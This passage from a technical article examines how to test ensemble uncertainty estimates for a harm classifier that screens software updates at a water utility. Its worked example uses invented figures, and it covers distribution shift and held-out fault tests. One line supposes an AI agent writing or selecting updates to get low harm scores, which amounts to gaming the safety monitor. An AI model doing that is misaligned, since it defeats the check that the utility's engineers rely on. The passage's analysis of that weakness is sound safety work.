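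Log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct answers, can even be higher for the worse approximation. Yao and colleagues trained networks on data from a curve, with none from the middle of its range. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, was properly uncertain in the gap. A method that needs less computation predicted the same average curve with far too little uncertainty, but scored −0.25 on test data against −0.42 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The true curve happened to lie near the average, so the unjustified confidence raised the score. Sheinkman and Wade left log-likelihood out of their comparison of Bayesian networks for a similar reason.

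On a second problem, where the prior suited the data, these scores were more useful but still incomplete. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 84% of the test points, close to the reference's 86%. But its average log-likelihood was −6.65, compared with −1.40 for the reference, which suggests the ensemble was badly wrong about some of the points it missed.

A good log-likelihood is still a good reason to choose a model for ordinary predictions. But it depends both on whether the prior suits the data and on whether the method has approximated the posterior under that prior, and it doesn't separate the two.

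### Shifted inputs and different pretrained bases

Counts of past outcomes apply only to cases like the past ones. For unfamiliar cases, the tester has to find out whether the ensemble becomes less confident or its members start to disagree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates ensembles that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring disagreement doesn't involve comparing a new input with the training inputs. The tester therefore has to check by experiment whether disagreement flags unfamiliar inputs.

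Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, ran such experiments with ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 image classifiers:

- On photographs selected to fool this type of classifier, adding members did not improve accuracy.
- On corrupted photographs, adding members improved the probability given to correct labels but made the calibration error worse.
- On photographs of objects from none of the classes in the training data, the ensembles were more confident, on average, than on ordinary test photographs.

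The epinet was much better than the ensembles at joint predictions on the first two sets, but it too could hardly distinguish the unknown objects from familiar ones by confidence. Lu and colleagues also rescaled the predictions with a temperature tuned on ordinary photographs. Rescaling generally didn't help on shifted photographs and sometimes made the predictions considerably worse. It needs extra care for rare harms because a temperature below 1 makes small probabilities smaller.

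A test closer to the problem of unknown harms leaves out one kind of harm at a time. The utility could remove every record of a sensor fault from the training data, retrain the ensemble, and check whether it flags updates that cause sensor faults. Repeating this for ten kinds of fault gives a rough estimate of how often the ensemble would flag a new kind. If it flags six of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 26% to 88%. The records contain only faults that somebody noticed, so the estimate may be too high for faults that are hard to see.

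The tester should then repeat these experiments with members built on a different pretrained model, because adding members built on the same model can't reveal the errors they all share. If the second ensemble flags a different set of held-out faults, the result depends on the pretrained model as well as the data.

The sample size in this test is the number of bases, not the number of members. If ensembles on three bases all catch a particular fault, then by the zero-count formula up to 63% of comparable bases could still miss it. Few organisations have three suitable independent bases, because developers often pretrain on much the same text or images.

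### A decision about a five-member classifier

Suppose the water utility has a harm classifier that estimates the probability that an update will stop the pumps. The classifier is an ensemble of five models, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. The test results below are invented.

| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hypotheses | In 300 small trainings, 24 sightings of a 10% hypothesis and none of a 1% hypothesis | About right at 10%, probably too few at 1% |
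| Joint predictions | Ten-label loss 1% below a single network's | The members hardly differ |
| Sampled posterior | Where 2% of samples predict a stoppage, 0.4% of members do | Rare warnings are a fifth as common as they should be |
| Low predictions | No stoppages in 3,200 past updates scored below 0.001 | The rate among such updates is below 0.00094 |
| Shifted inputs | 6 of 10 held-out faults flagged, and 4 and 7 with two other bases | The classifier misses many new faults |

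The first three tests show that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly. The fourth result is still useful because the outcomes of 3,200 updates directly bound the average risk, whatever hypotheses the members represent. For new updates from the same mix, the utility can rely on that bound instead of on agreement among five networks, which could miss up to 45% of the posterior mass.

The limit of 0.00094 supports approving low-scored updates if the harm from a stoppage is less than about 1,000 times the benefit of an update. At a thousand approvals a year, that limit still allows nearly one stoppage a year on average.

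The utility could reasonably accept the classifier for these uses:

- Approving updates scored below 0.001 without inspection, if they involve only controllers and components that were common among the 3,200 and a stoppage is within the limit of 1,000.
- Deciding which of the remaining updates engineers should inspect first.
- Sending an update for inspection when any single member gives a high harm probability, even if the average is low.

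Engineers should write the list of familiar controllers and components themselves, because testing on held-out faults showed that the classifier's confidence does not reliably indicate what is unfamiliar.

The utility should reject it for these:

- Approving an update to a new type of controller, even if all five members give it a probability close to zero.
- Supplying a cautious bound. The highest of five similar predictions is little more than the average under another name.
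- Estimating the probability of a particular hidden fault.
- Screening updates that an AI agent has written or selected to get low scores. Such updates no longer come from the mix that the utility tested.
- Approving anything that could cause harm more than 1,000 times as large as the benefit, such as contaminating the water supply.

In these cases, the classifier should withhold approval. As with the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose, the refusal can trigger a safe fallback, such as keeping the current software until engineers have tried the update on a test bench.

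Adding members would do little to widen the accepted uses, because they would share the same pretrained model and training recipe. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 would require about 30,000 low-scored updates without a stoppage. If the utility replaces the pretrained model, it must repeat the fourth test, because the new classifier will give low scores to a different set of updates. It can reuse the old outcomes if none were used to train the replacement.
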